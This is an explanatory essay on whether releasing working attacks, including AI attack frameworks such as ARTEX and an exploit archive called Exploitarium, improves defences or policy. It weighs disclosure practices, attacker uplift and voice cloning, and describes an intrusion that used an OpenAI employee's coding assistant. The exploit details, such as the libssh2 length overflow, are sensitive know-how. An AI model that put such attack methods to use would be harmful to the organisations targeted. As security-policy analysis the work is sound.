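# Does publishing working AI attacks change policy or improve defences?

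## What releasing an offensive AI proof-of-concept means

An offensive AI proof-of-concept is a working demonstration of an attack carried out with the help of an AI system, or against one. Researchers, hobbyists and companies sometimes publish such demonstrations, or the model or tool behind them, to prove that a danger is real and to force a response. The question is whether publishing a working attack leads to better defences or new policy, and whether any gain outweighs the help it gives attackers.

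In July 2026 a developer published ARTEX on the code-sharing site GitHub for use in authorised security testing. The program lets a language model plan and run network intrusions. By 13 November criminals had used it widely enough to prompt an FBI alert, *Threat Overview of ARTEX Autonomous Penetration Testing Framework* (2026). Copies were still spreading then, although the developer had withdrawn the original.

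### Terms borrowed from software security

Most of the vocabulary comes from software security, where people have argued about publishing attacks for decades. Many of the standard definitions come from CERT/CC, a centre at Carnegie Mellon University that has coordinated reports of software flaws since 1988. CERT/CC's *Exploits, Malware, and Incidents* defines an *exploit* as "software that uses a vulnerability to achieve some effect", such as a script that gets past a login page without a password. For AI systems, the term must also cover procedures, because a carefully worded request can bypass a chatbot's safety rules without any programming.

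A *proof-of-concept* (PoC) is a working demonstration that an attack is possible, but people use the term loosely. In *Oh, what people would do with my knife?*, Al Alsadi, Kustosch and colleagues interviewed 16 people who write PoCs for ordinary software and found that they used the term for anything from a harmless crash to an attack that is ready to use. One accepts only "automated code that anyone can run and get the same results". Another's ideal is a program that gives the user complete control of a machine once they type in its address. A third sees PoCs purely as a way to get things fixed. People who disagree about "publishing the PoC" may therefore have different things in mind.

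A *patch* is a change to software that removes a flaw, such as the update a phone installs overnight. It protects only those who install it. CERT/CC's *The CERT Guide to Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure* (2017) distinguishes the product (such as Windows 11) from the instance (such as one server running Windows 11). After the maker fixes the product, somebody has to install the patch on each instance.

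A *zero-day* is a flaw that someone exploits or makes public before a patch exists. For example, a browser flaw is a zero-day if a researcher posts it on Monday and the maker releases a fix on Friday. But CERT/CC's *Improving Definitions of Common Terms* lists three competing meanings each for a zero-day vulnerability, a zero-day exploit and a zero-day attack, depending on whether the days are counted from when the maker learns of the flaw, when the public does, or when a fix exists. It also includes the term "forever day" for a flaw that will probably never get a patch, perhaps because the maker has gone out of business.

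*Full disclosure* means publishing a flaw's details, often with an exploit, without waiting for the maker to fix it. For example, a researcher might post attack code for a router to a public mailing list after giving the manufacturer a few hours' notice or none. Under *coordinated disclosure*, the researcher tells the manufacturer privately and publishes after a fix or an agreed deadline. The *embargo* is the agreed period of secrecy, for example sixty days, while engineers write and test the fix.

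CERT/CC's *What is Vulnerability Coordination?* says that coordinated disclosure typically ends in a limited publication, which leaves out the proof-of-concept or other technical details, and that it may become full disclosure if the finder and vendor cannot agree on a date. CERT/CC prefers coordination, but its *Troubleshooting Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure* accepts that a finder can validly choose to go public. CERT/CC avoids the older phrase "responsible disclosure" because vendors call it irresponsible to publish without a patch, while finders call it irresponsible to take too long to release one.

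Embargoes also have weaknesses. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency's *Establishing a Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure Program to Work With Security Researchers* (2026), guidance from five government and national security bodies, warns that attackers may find the flaw independently while others keep it secret, and that each additional party told about it makes a leak more likely. One developer interviewed by Al Alsadi and colleagues rarely gives vendors his real attack code because others told him that their submissions had appeared online a few days later.

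An *open-weight model* is an AI model whose parameters, the numbers produced by training, anyone can download and run. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives DeepSeek R1 as an example. It distinguishes these models from open-source ones because developers of open-weight models usually keep back the training code and data. Nobody can recall a downloaded copy. The developer can publish a safer version, but anyone who kept the old one can still run it, which makes a dangerous open-weight model close to a forever day.

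An *AI attack framework* is software that lets a language model plan and run hacking tools with little human direction. CISA's *Defending Against Malicious Use of Agentic Offensive Frameworks* (2026) uses the term "agentic offensive framework" and gives ARTEX, PentAGI and HexStrike as examples. ARTEX contains no model, so the operator connects one from an outside provider. The framework and the model are released separately, usually by different people, and an attacker needs both.

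These terms all assume that somebody can write a patch, which is sometimes untrue for AI. CERT/CC describes publishing a warning that image and data classifiers trained by gradient descent, the standard method, will misclassify inputs that an attacker has altered in the right way. It had no obvious party to notify first, because the inventors of the method do not run the affected systems and nobody has a list of the companies that do. The problem is worse when a cloned voice fools a bank's customer, because much of the weakness lies in people's trust in a familiar voice. Where no one can produce a fix, an embargo has no natural end, and the finder has to decide what to publish without the usual software compromise of waiting for a patch.

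### From a bare announcement to a ready-made tool

Release is a matter of degree, though public argument tends to treat it as a yes-or-no choice. Solaiman (2023), in *The Gradient of Generative AI Release*, set out six levels of access to a generative model: fully closed, staged, hosted, API, downloadable and fully open. *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (2023) likewise calls the choice between open and closed a false dichotomy, and adds that the benefits and risks depend on which components the developer makes public. Both works concern models, but demonstrations of attacks span a similar range, which the table below orders roughly by how much of the attack is shared.

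| Form of demonstration | What a defender gets | What a legislator gets | What an attacker gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bare announcement | A reason to look, with no means of checking | A claim worth as much as the speaker's reputation | The knowledge that the attack is possible |
| Live demo or video | Evidence of the effect, few details for a repair | Something a non-expert can watch and grasp | Confirmation, and perhaps clues to the method |
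| Paper without code | A method to analyse and defend against | Findings that advisers can examine | A design to rebuild, given skill and time |
| Restricted access | Hands-on testing, for those whom the developer admits | Reports from testers other than the developer | Nothing directly, unless an insider or a stolen login provides it |
| Published code | The means to reproduce the attack and test a fix | Confirmation from any expert who runs it | Working parts to adapt |
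| Published model weights | Unlimited study, and a base for defensive tools | The same confirmation, and a release no order can undo | A lasting capability, for those with the hardware and skill to use it |
| Ready-to-run tool | A quick test of one's own systems | Proof that a novice can do it | An attack that needs little skill |

The order is not strict. A very detailed paper can give away more than a closely watched trial account.

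The sharpest distinction is between restricted access and published code. *Restricted access* means letting chosen or vetted users work with a capability without publishing it. Anthropic did this in June 2026, when it limited its Mythos 5 model to specific partner companies and released Fable 5 to the public, according to *SEC536*, a page from the security training organisation SANS. The policy researcher Toby Shevlane generalised this idea as "structured access". *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) summarises it as offering the capability through a controlled interface, which lets the developer enforce rules, monitor what users do and revoke their access. The developer loses all of these powers over any files it publishes. In a *staged release*, the developer publishes weaker versions first and watches for misuse, as OpenAI did with its text generator GPT-2 in 2019. This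 keeps some control over later releases, but none over versions already published.

Withholding the code does not keep a method secret for long, at least in software. One developer in the study by Al Alsadi and colleagues compares the old and patched versions of a program to work out what the maker changed, then writes attack code from that. CERT/CC accordingly describes the aim of limited disclosure as slowing attackers down until a fix is in place.

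Legislators seem to gain little from the lower rows of the table. A parliamentary committee, which will not compile any code, needs a reason to believe the claim and some sense of how bad the result would be. A live demonstration can supply much of both, whereas an attacker's gains keep growing down to the last row. If that is right, the releases in the lower rows add little political effect and give attackers considerable help. But announcements are easy to make, and a company that calls its own product dangerous may be advertising it. Officials and software makers have grounds to discount a danger that no outsider can reproduce, and anyone who thinks they generally do discount it will want at least the code in public.

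### Warnings, testers' tools and harmful products

A PoC meant as a warning is written to persuade, and it has served its purpose once the flaw is gone. Its author can show only as much as is needed to convince people, and can design it to do no damage. For example, one interviewee in Al Alsadi and colleagues' study wrote an attack that only paused a database, to avoid crashing the system.

Unlike a warning, a tool for penetration testers, who break into a client's network with permission, has to work quickly and reliably on many targets. Every improvement for them also helps criminals. *FBI flash alert says Artex tool automating cyberattacks at ‘machine speed’* (Greig, 2026) reports that ARTEX's developer described it as a tool for authorised testing, not as a warning, and denied responsibility for crimes that others committed with it. A developer in the interview study reasons in the same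 way, comparing an exploit to a knife, which can feed a family or kill someone. A PoC released as a warning can also become a testing tool once it is fully automated, and another interviewee thinks a good PoC should eventually automate every step so that a testing team or the vendor can simply run it.

Some products turn out to be harmful even though nobody released them to demonstrate a risk. A company or hobbyist releases an image generator for ordinary use, and some users adapt it to make sexual images of real people without their consent. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024) identifies this as a new risk. If a law follows, it responds to harm people have already suffered, so it shouldn't count as a success for publishing attacks as warnings.

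A stranger can do the same things with a downloaded file whatever its developer intended, so all of these releases are evidence about how attackers behave. They differ as evidence about whether releasing an attack persuades people. Misuse of ARTEX is good evidence that attackers adopt free tools but poor evidence about whether warnings work, because its developer did not release it as a warning.

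### What to measure, and against what

*Repair* means that someone removes the flaw or blocks the attack and that the protection reaches the people at risk, so counting released patches would overstate it. *Official action* covers laws, regulations, binding orders and prosecutions. Advisories also count, but for less, because nobody has to follow them. *Attacker uptake* means that people use the published attack, or a recognisable descendant of it, against targets who have not agreed. Downloads are a poor measure of uptake because testers, students and curious people download it too.

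Measuring the effect of publishing an attack means estimating the difference between what happened and what would have happened if its author had kept quiet or told only the system's maker. A maker may patch a flaw a week after publication because of the publication, or because its engineers had already been working on the fix for a month.

The useful measure for repair is the *exposure window*, the time between the first usable attack and when a system is protected against it. Red Hat, a software company, uses the term "vulnerability window" for a narrower period, from a flaw's publication until a fix or workaround is available. This excludes any time attackers knew about the flaw before publication and any delay before customers install the fix.

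Publishing an exploit is hard to compare with reporting the flaw privately, as a hypothetical case shows. A researcher publishes an exploit on day 30, the maker issues a patch under pressure on day 40, and a hospital installs it on day 70. If the researcher had reported the flaw privately, the maker would have issued the patch on day 100, attackers would have worked out the flaw from the patch by day 105, and the hospital would have installed it on day 130.

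If a criminal group had secretly held the same exploit since day 0, publication cuts the hospital's exposure window from 130 days to 70. If nobody else had found the flaw, publication lengthens the window from 25 days (day 105 to day 130) to 40 (day 30 to day 70). Whether publication shortens or lengthens the window therefore depends on whether someone already had the attack, which the researcher usually cannot know. Even in the first case, publication leaves the hospital open to every attacker for 40 days instead of 25, although it ends the criminal group's access 60 days sooner.

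The matching idea for attacker uptake is *counterfactual uplift*, meaning what a release adds to an attacker's ability beyond what was already within reach. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* calls this "marginal risk" and argues that the baseline must be stated. For an open model, the baseline could be the status quo or the same model behind a company's interface. The second comparison has to account for users sometimes getting around the interface's safeguards. The baseline should also allow for defences that improve in response, some of which the released model may help to build.

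A tool can give attackers uplift without giving them new techniques. CISA finds that AI attack frameworks add speed and scale but don't change attackers' techniques or the flaws they target. An assessment based only on whether ARTEX could do something a skilled human could not would put its uplift near zero and miss the larger number of victims. Uplift also shrinks with time. If others would have published an equivalent tool by the spring, a release in the autumn gave attackers a head start of some months, and only the harm done in those months should be counted.

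Official action is the hardest outcome to attribute to a demonstration. Software has thousands of flaws, so researchers can compare those that have public exploits with those that don't, but a legislature passes a given law only once. The evidence is therefore circumstantial: whether a draft of the bill predates the demonstration, whether its sponsors cited the demonstration or something else, and whether other countries that saw the same demonstration acted.

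## The case for publishing working attacks

People who publish working attacks mostly argue that a software maker has little reason to fix a flaw while it can deny that the flaw matters, and that it can no longer deny this once a working attack is public. They also argue that defenders need the attack to tell whether their protections would stop it, and that secrecy barely hinders serious attackers, who can find the same flaw themselves and may already have it. Someone can accept some of these claims and reject others, and the evidence for them is uneven.

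### Makers who ignore private reports

The argument developed on mailing lists in the 1990s. At the time, CERT/CC reported flaws to software makers privately and withheld the details until a fix existed, so a maker could take as long as it liked. Impatient researchers posted full details of flaws, often with exploit code, on Bugtraq, a list that started in 1993.

The security writer Bruce Schneier gave the best-known defence of publishing working attacks in a 2007 essay. As he tells it, researchers first reported flaws privately, and companies ignored them. Researchers then announced that flaws existed without giving details, and companies called the flaws theoretical. Companies started fixing flaws only when researchers published everything. Schneier argues that a flaw hurts customers far more than it hurts the company, so the company treats it as a public relations problem, which publication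 makes worse. He also thinks companies respond to private reports today only because publication remains a threat. But in a 2000 essay he called it irresponsible to distribute easy-to-use attack tools, though he approved of demonstration code.

In 2005 Aviram Jenik of the company Beyond Security asked two such lists for an administrator who could explain what public exploits were good for, in response to an industry analyst who believed that customers gain nothing from them. Evanchik (2005), in *RE: Publishing exploit code - what is it good for*, replied that without a public exploit a software maker takes its time, assuming that nobody is using the flaw, "but how could anyone be so sure?" He also thought an exploit could do temporary harm and still improve security overall. His example was Blaster, a worm that spread through Windows machines in 2003, after which people learned to patch and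 Microsoft turned firewalls on by default. Blaster is an awkward example to use in favour of publishing exploits, because the owners of the infected machines bore the harm.

Researchers' complaints about neglect have continued. In spring 2026 a researcher known as Nightmare-Eclipse, who said Microsoft had ignored them, released exploits for six unpatched Windows flaws without notice. Attackers had used three of the six by the end of May, according to Paganini (2026) in *Microsoft Calls the Zero-Day Dumps Irresponsible. The Researcher Says Microsoft Started It*. Microsoft said the releases put its customers at "unnecessary risk" (quoted in Computer Weekly's *Microsoft hits out over irresponsible vulnerability disclosure*) and invoked its Digital Crimes Unit. Rapid7 (2026), a security company, reports that disclosure specialists worry that invoking the unit could scare other researchers away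 from working with Microsoft. Nightmare-Eclipse apparently went on to release a seventh exploit within hours of Microsoft's June patches.

AI has changed the complaint somewhat. CPO Magazine reports that critics of Microsoft's position consider the customary 90 days for private repair outdated when a model may find hundreds of flaws in minutes. Risky Bulletin's *Researcher drops giant cache of zero-day exploits* (2026) predicts that researchers with many findings will publish them instead of reporting each one and waiting months for a reply. But a maker overwhelmed by reports isn't denying that the flaws exist. A public exploit might still get one flaw fixed before others, but that advantage disappears once everybody publishes.

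### How exploit writers decide

In a study published at the USENIX Security conference in 2026, Al Alsadi and colleagues interviewed 16 exploit writers about how they make this choice. The participants, all men, came from five continents and were recruited through social media, conferences and professional contacts. Each had written at least one exploit from start to finish. Most interviews lasted 45 to 60 minutes. Where they could, the researchers verified the men's claims by checking public credits for finding flaws or watching exploits run on a shared screen. Two researchers coded every transcript independently and agreed closely (a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.857, where 1 is perfect agreement).

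The researchers conclude that the maker's response influences the decision to publish more than anything else. One interviewee reported a flaw to Microsoft, but the company gave him neither a fix nor a reward. "Nothing happened so I throw that script on the web," he said, and three days later a patch arrived through Windows Update. Another interviewee tried to report a flaw in smart lights, but the maker told him to go away. According to the researchers, he too then published to put pressure on the company.

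Some interviewees also allow time for patching. One publishes only after a patch exists and users have had a few months to install it. Another keeps fully working attack code to himself for a year or two. The interviewee with the smart lights doesn't mention a deadline in his first message, because threats bring lawyers, and says he doesn't much care about going public anyway. The study therefore gives some support to Schneier's account, in which publication is mainly a way to get vendors to act when they don't respond to private reports.

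The three-day patch is a very clear example of that remedy, but the account is one man's recollection, and Microsoft may already have been working on the fix. Evidence from sixteen volunteers can show how exploit writers think about makers, but not how often publishing works.

Several interviewees place responsibility for misuse elsewhere. The man who compared an exploit to a knife meant that whoever uses the tool answers for the result. Al Alsadi and colleagues call this "responsibility externalization" and think it helps an exploit's author carry on by relieving him of a psychological burden. Not everyone in the study is convinced. One man thinks it irresponsible to give weapons to people who can't handle them. Another distanced himself from the work after a full exploit he had helped write reached the wrong hands and harmed several organisations.

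The knife argument also fits badly with the rest of the case for publishing. Someone who justifies a release by the patches it leads to is judging it by its consequences, which also include the break-ins.

### What defenders do with a working attack

JKU's *Disclosing Proof-of-Concept (PoC) Exploits for Vulnerabilities*, a post from an Austrian university's security institute, argues that published exploits help people who build protections. A full exploit is a free test that a developer can run on any machine to see whether the hole is open, and run again after later changes to the software. A failed attack, however, doesn't prove that the hole is closed. The author admits to lacking the skill to write such an exploit from even a detailed description, and says many others who build protections lack it too. Exploits with good explanations also teach designers which parts of a system are brittle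 and need isolating. The argument assumes that the maker has been notified and that everyone has had reasonable time to patch, so it supports publishing exploits eventually.

Security teams also write detection rules, which tell monitoring software what an attack looks like. Anyday Security's *“No Public PoC” Is Dead* (2026) argues that nobody can trust a rule without testing it against a real exploit. Anyday, which runs a service built on this idea, gives its exploits only to defenders whose identity it has verified. If this works, defenders can test with real exploits without those exploits becoming public, but the service excludes any defender the company doesn't know or won't admit.

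Douglas McKee, who directs vulnerability intelligence at Rapid7, wants wider release of exploit code. In SC Media's *The case for publishing proof-of-concept code in an AI world*, he argues that well-funded attackers will write their own exploit for any flaw worth using, whether or not researchers publish one, so secrecy leaves only defenders without it. He thinks AI helps both sides, and says security companies can now give a new exploit to a model and get detection rules within seconds.

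McKee concedes that unskilled attackers run public code they don't understand, and that this makes exploitation more likely. In his opening example, from December 2025, attackers used a public exploit for React2Shell, a flaw in widely used web software, and targeted more than 50 organisations within hours. He thinks an exploit that only capable attackers hold is far more dangerous than a public one in unskilled hands. That may be right for a ministry that a foreign intelligence service wants to spy on, but it seems less likely for a small business whose main danger is whoever downloads the public code. His argument also needs detection rules to reach customers before attackers do. Even if a model writes a rule in seconds, it still has to get into the customer's monitoring system.

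### Exploitarium

In June 2026 a pseudonymous researcher tried full disclosure on a large scale. Without warning any of the maintainers, the researcher published working attacks on open-source programs, including the Linux kernel, the VLC video player and the file compressor 7-Zip, in a GitHub archive named Exploitarium. Poireault (2026), in *Researcher Explains Release of Undisclosed Zero-Day Exploits*, dates the first publication to 27 June and counts more than 30 exploits within a few days. LevelBlue, a security company, found entries from 23 June in its later review, *Exploitarium* (2026), and treats the 27th as the day people noticed the archive.

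The researcher found the flaws by using OpenAI's models to automate fuzzing, which means feeding a program malformed input until it misbehaves. Risky Bulletin quotes the researcher as saying that a top model adds little when a person supervises well, and that "I did, in fact, hand-type" the exploits. LevelBlue's breakdown suggests that a person also chose some of the targets. Of 35 project folders, 19 concern memory errors, which fuzzing is good at finding, but 13 concern flaws in the logic of web applications and logins, which fuzzing rarely finds without human direction.

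bikini's stated reason for publishing *exploitarium* was to draw people into security research, not to respond to neglectful makers. On the archive's front page, bikini told readers that nobody had reported the flaws, invited them to do so and take the credit, and asked them not to abuse the code. The researcher told Poireault that beginners find old flaws less interesting and are put off by having to install outdated software to practise on. This is a real teaching problem, but beginners can already practise on deliberately vulnerable programs without exposing anyone.

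Risky Bulletin reports that several projects learned of the flaws from the archive and began working on patches. According to Poireault, by 2 July the archive listed twelve flaws with new CVE numbers, the identifiers the security industry uses to catalogue flaws.

| CVE number | Software | Flaw |
|---|---|---|
| CVE-2026-58049 | FFmpeg | Memory corruption in a video decoder |
| CVE-2026-58050 | libssh2 | Memory overflow on 32-bit systems |
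| CVE-2026-58051 | libssh2 | Memory error while clearing a list of keys |
| CVE-2026-58052 | 7-Zip | Extracted files lose the Windows warning about downloads |
| CVE-2026-58053 | Gitea act_runner | Escape from an isolated container to the host machine |
| CVE-2026-58054 | MyBB | Users can gain higher privileges |
| CVE-2026-58055 | nghttp2 | Smuggling of web requests through its proxy |
| CVE-2026-58056 | RustDesk | Unauthorised remote input and screen access |
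| CVE-2026-58057 | Flowise | Running of an attacker's code on Windows |
| CVE-2026-58058 | Nmap | Crashes during some network scans |
| CVE-2026-58592 | Ladybird | Running of an attacker's code in the browser |
| CVE-2026-58593 | NodeBB | Forged forum posts |

Ubuntu, a version of Linux, has since shipped fixes for the two libssh2 flaws, according to Mondoo's *USN-8532-1*. The act_runner flaw scores 9.9 out of 10 for severity, and Field Effect could find no fixed version of the program on 2 July (*Exploitarium repository publishes exploit research affecting widely used software*, 2026). Publication probably brought these flaws to their maintainers' attention, but an email, which the researcher never tried, might have done so too.

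Defenders used the code much as advocates of publishing would expect. Ethan Andrews, a security analyst at the manufacturer Federal Signal Corporation, wrote 44 detection rules as new entries appeared in the archive and gave them away. His rules work in Microsoft's monitoring tools, so other organisations could load them directly. Some of that work was needed only because the archive had made the attacks available to attackers.

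The most serious vulnerability in the archive, CVE-2026-55200, is a weak example of the archive's value. It is in libssh2, which programs such as curl, Git and PHP use to connect securely to servers. The Hacker News (2026) explains that an incoming packet states its own length, and that libssh2 rejected lengths below 1 but set no upper limit. When libssh2 added a few bytes to an enormous length, the sum wrapped round to a tiny number, much as a car's mileage counter rolls over to zero. The program then reserved a tiny piece of memory and wrote the whole packet into it, so a malicious server could overwrite neighbouring memory and perhaps take control. The fix was a check that rejects packets over a maximum size.

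Somebody else had already reported this flaw. MITRE's *CVE-2026-55200* (2026), the official record, credits Tristan Madani with finding it. The libssh2 maintainers merged the repair on 12 June, and the security company VulnCheck announced the flaw on 17 June. When Coopersmith (2026), in *Re: libssh2*, pointed a security mailing list to the archive's exploit on 23 June, the link already contained the CVE number. The exploit therefore can't have caused the repair. But it appeared before libssh2 had issued a finished release with the repair, so anyone waiting for that release was exposed to a public attack.

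How much harm followed is less clear than the early headlines suggested. Andrews told Poireault that attackers were actively exploiting the libssh2 flaw. SC Media's *Anonymous researcher dumps zero-day exploits for multiple software products*, relaying The Register, listed two flaws under attack, the libssh2 one and CVE-2026-20896 in the code-hosting program Gitea. Field Effect points out that the Gitea flaw didn't come from the archive. A different researcher had reported it privately, and Gitea had fixed it. Arctic Wolf (2026), another security company, knew of no publicly confirmed attacks using the libssh2 flaw. CIRCL's (2026) copy of the official record for that flaw, updated on 1 July, gave CISA's rating as "poc", which means that an exploit exists but not that anyone is known to have used it.

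LevelBlue, writing later, still called the claims of exploitation unverified, and the best-known claim of harm from Exploitarium remains unproven. The published code ran in a controlled local setting and would have needed more work to become a reliable attack, which would have depended on the particular program and its memory protections. Attacks may still have happened without being confirmed, especially as libssh2 is included in products whose owners may not know it is there.

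LevelBlue also found that the archive kept growing after most reporters had moved on, and counted 204 files. At least one outsider had contributed entries on flaws in OpenVPN's Windows driver, with suggested fixes. Some entries in the archive were serious, but parts of the security community dismissed others as trivial by-products of fuzzing. Volunteers and security teams had to work out in public which entries were serious, when the code was already available to attackers.

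### Publishing AI attacks as a warning

Companies can't repair some weaknesses, such as people's trust in a familiar voice. Someone who publishes an AI attack on such a weakness may be trying to reach the public and legislators instead, hoping that a working attack will make an abstract danger hard to dismiss. Firesheep, a 2010 browser add-on for taking over strangers' accounts on open Wi-Fi, did this for a weakness that experts already knew about. The political consultant behind the January 2024 robocall that used a clone of Biden's voice also described the call as a warning.

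A live demonstration may be enough to convince legislators, who can ask an independent expert to repeat it if they suspect a trick. Publishers sometimes reason that legislators will ignore a danger until many people can cause it. They may be right, but they are then relying on misuse to force a response, and the victims haven't agreed to take part.

The case for publishing is stronger when publication acts as a check on AI companies, which often judge the safety of their own products. A company that receives a private report can decide whether the finding is genuine, how serious it is and whether the repair worked, with no outsider in a position to disagree. In July 2026, researchers at the security company Hacktron got past OpenAI's defences by combining a flaw in an image decoder, which they reached through OpenAI's public forum, with a mistake in the company's login system (rootxharsh,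 s1r1us and iamnoooob, 2026, *Hacking OpenAI*). This gave them several employees' ChatGPT accounts and, through those, access to internal code. To prove they had this access without reading anything sensitive, they used an employee's coding assistant to open a proposed change in OpenAI's main code repository, and later published its number.

OpenAI could look up the number in its own records, so it could not easily deny the break-in. The researchers published about seven weeks after the break-in, which suggests that checking a company doesn't require surprising it. But this was an ordinary security flaw, which a company can fix permanently. It is harder for outsiders to verify whether a model still gives dangerous answers, because the company changes the model and may say the problem is gone. A published method lets anyone repeat the test on the new version, much as the JKU post advocates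 for ordinary software. A panel of outside testers could do the same with a secret method, provided the company doesn't choose the panel. Whether the method has to be public therefore depends largely on whether such a panel exists.

### Alarm fatigue

A warning also uses up some of its audience's attention. Shubham Shah, a co-founder of the security company Assetnote, made this objection in an exasperated post on 2 December 2026, *can we stop with the vulnerability fear, uncertainty and doubt, please*. Shah (2026) accepts that AI now finds obscure and complex flaws and that makers should patch them, but he objects to turning each one into a media event. Security teams have to respond to whatever reaches the mainstream press, sometimes at the weekend, and he fears they will respond more slowly when a truly dangerous flaw appears.

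Shah would reserve the loudest alarms for flaws that are easy to exploit and likely to lead to mass compromise. He thinks Log4shell and react2shell qualify, because attackers could use them with few preconditions and went on to compromise systems en masse, but that Java4shell, php2shell and nginx2shell, all from the three months before his post, do not. To judge how easy a flaw is to exploit, he asks whether an attack takes a request or two or requires the attacker to send 100 gigabytes and hope it works. Some finders do use very strong language. Eight days before Shah's post, *Disclosing an Internet Breaker* (Leano, 2026) described a flaw that the security company Xint had found in nginx, a widely used web server.

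Part of the answer to Shah comes from his own account. His team found the java4shell flaw as early as 22 September but didn't tell Oracle, which maintains Java, because it affected few types of chip and was awkward to exploit. He calls that a shame. Another firm, Calif, later found it too. Kershaw (2026) reports in *This Week In Security* that its details leaked in November, before the embargo ended. The same thing had happened to Calif's php2shell a month earlier, and PHP's developers had to rush out their release. Two teams therefore found the same flaw within a couple of months, which supports the claim that keeping a flaw secret doesn't stop others from finding it. The leaks also suggest that some of the lost weekends were due to broken embargoes, not publicity. However, if Shah is right that the flaw was impractical, his team's silence probably did little harm.

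Supporters of publication can also argue that a working exploit helps answer both of Shah's questions. Anyone competent who runs it can see how many requests it takes and which machines it works on, while a press release with a frightening name provides neither detail. On this view, the way to counter exaggerated warnings is to publish more technical detail. That works for engineers who have time to test the exploit, but Exploitarium gave them some 35 projects to examine at once. It is less useful to a security chief whose board has just seen the story on the news. Shah offers his experience but no measurements, so nobody can yet say whether tired defenders patch more slowly.

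## The case for withholding working attacks

People who would withhold a working attack often accept that publishing attacks has made ordinary software safer, but they doubt that it does the same for AI. They think a publisher has to justify releasing the attack itself as well as the warning that comes with it.

### Who gains from a publication

*The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (Shevlane and Dafoe, 2020) made the first argument in detail. It followed the dispute over GPT-2, in which both sides borrowed from software security. OpenAI described its staged release as an experiment in responsible disclosure. Two master's students at Brown University rebuilt and published a version of the model to show that an attacker could rebuild it too. One of the students objected that software researchers often wait only about a month, while OpenAI was waiting several. Richard Socher,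 chief scientist at Salesforce, first criticised OpenAI's delay because he thought such models weren't dangerous. When his own team later published one, he said they were dangerous and gave that as a reason to share them.

Shevlane and Dafoe judge whether such borrowing is sound by comparing how much a publication helps attackers do harm with how much it helps defenders prevent it.

When considering attackers, Shevlane and Dafoe first ask about "counterfactual possession", meaning whether attackers would have had the knowledge anyway. An attacker might discover it alone, learn it from other attackers, or read it in somebody else's paper. Shevlane and Dafoe tell researchers to ignore the last possibility when deciding whether to publish, since everyone can use the excuse that a rival will publish soon. They want each researcher to ask instead what the whole field should do. This advice is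 for choosing a policy, and the chance of a rival's paper still matters when estimating what a single release did.

To use published knowledge, attackers have to come across it, understand it and supply whatever it leaves out. Knowledge meant for defence can help them too, because they can learn from a detector's design what to avoid.

The people who gain most from a publication are therefore skilled enough to use it but not skilled enough to have found its contents themselves. Shevlane and Dafoe call this range of skill the "Goldilocks zone", and its width depends on what the author releases. A scientific insight mainly helps people who were already close to it, code helps weaker programmers, and trained weights help people who can't afford the training. Exploit code that runs by itself extends the zone to novices. McKee points out that well-funded attackers write their own exploits, but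 this only partly answers Shevlane and Dafoe, who count all likely wrongdoers, including those who could never write an exploit.

They ask the same two questions about defenders, and three more: how many extra people will start working on a solution, whether a good solution exists, and how hard it is to get that solution to everyone at risk.

The answers to these questions favour disclosing software flaws. A maker can often write a patch within weeks, the patch removes the flaw completely, and automatic updates deliver it. Attackers may well find flaws themselves, since software has a constant supply of them. Shevlane and Dafoe think this is a reasonable argument for disclosure, at least once the maker has had time to prepare a patch. Their argument therefore doesn't cover a release like Exploitarium, whose author warned no one.

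Publishing attacks works much less well for locks than for software, because locks are harder to fix. In 2003 a researcher with a background in computer security published a way to work out a building's master key from one of its ordinary keys. He was following the customs of his field, where flaws are easy to repair. The only complete remedy for this one was to stop using master keys, which meant changing locks by hand, and locksmiths called him irresponsible.

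### A web-server flaw and a voice-cloning program

Shevlane and Dafoe think AI resembles the locks more often than the software, because AI can stand in for a person and so exploit the ways people deal with each other. For example, a researcher who published an exploit for a popular web server would fit the software case, while a developer who published a program that imitates anyone's voice from a short recording would fit the case of the locks.

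| Question | Exploit for a web server | Voice-cloning program |
|---|---|---|
| Would attackers have it anyway? | Quite possibly, since others can find the same flaw | Well-funded groups might, but most fraudsters couldn't build one |
| Can attackers use it? | Yes, with little skill if it runs by itself | Yes, with little skill |
| Does it tell defenders anything new? | Yes, if the maker didn't know about the flaw | Not much, if banks already know that voices can be cloned |
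| Who will work on a defence? | The server's own engineers | Banks, phone companies and families, with nobody in charge |
| Does a good defence exist? | Yes, a patch that removes the flaw | Only partial ones, such as calling the person back |
| How does the defence spread? | Through updates, often automatic | Through changes in the habits of millions of people |

Ease of use is a reason not to publish either the exploit or the cloning program. The other five answers are reasons to publish the exploit, at least after a private report, but reasons not to publish the cloning program.

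Whether a good defence exists matters most. Shevlane and Dafoe discuss criminals who faked the voice of a company's chief executive on the phone. The criminals exploited trust in a familiar voice, which is usually sensible. Patching a server takes away nothing that users wanted, but distrusting every familiar voice would make ordinary life harder. Just warning people, as some researchers proposed for machine-written text, can leave them with a problem they have no good way to solve.

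Publishing the program might help engineers build a detector for cloned voices. But using the detector would mean monitoring private calls, paying for a lot of computing and accepting false alarms about real people. Attackers can also train their systems to evade a detector. "Defending Against Neural Fake News" (2019) describes a test of this with Grover, a model that writes fake news articles. After the articles that Grover's own detector caught were removed, the remaining ones were harder to detect, unless the detector could learn from many of them.

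Shevlane and Dafoe call their analysis preliminary. They tentatively conclude that publication does more harm than good to security in "a significant fraction of cases" in AI, and they leave out other benefits of openness, such as scientific progress and scrutiny of laboratories. The answers also change over time, because withholding a cloning program protects few people once comparable ones are free to download.

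The answers for software have also changed since 2020, because AI has added to the work of the people who write patches. *The Ethics of Autonomous AI Agents for Offensive Security* (Happe, Cito and Wachter, 2026) describes this at cURL, a networking tool used by billions of devices. The share of reports to cURL's reward programme that were valid fell from a long-term 15% to 5% in 2025 as people submitted AI-written nonsense, and the project stopped paying rewards in early 2026. AI-assisted reports then improved so much that the maintainers now spend hours a day on good ones.

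### Separating the warning from the tool

The second argument for withholding is that a publisher can usually give the warning without the tool, so the benefit of the warning can't justify releasing the tool. For example, once a bank believes that criminals can clone voices, it can tell its staff to call customers back on a known number without having the cloning program. Caudill (2020), in *Utilitarian Nightmare*, asks whether it is ethical to release tools that let attackers exploit flaws they couldn't otherwise exploit. Opponents of free attack tools also argue that these tools spare attackers the cost of developing their own, as Litvak (2020) summarises in *Advanced Pasta Threat*.

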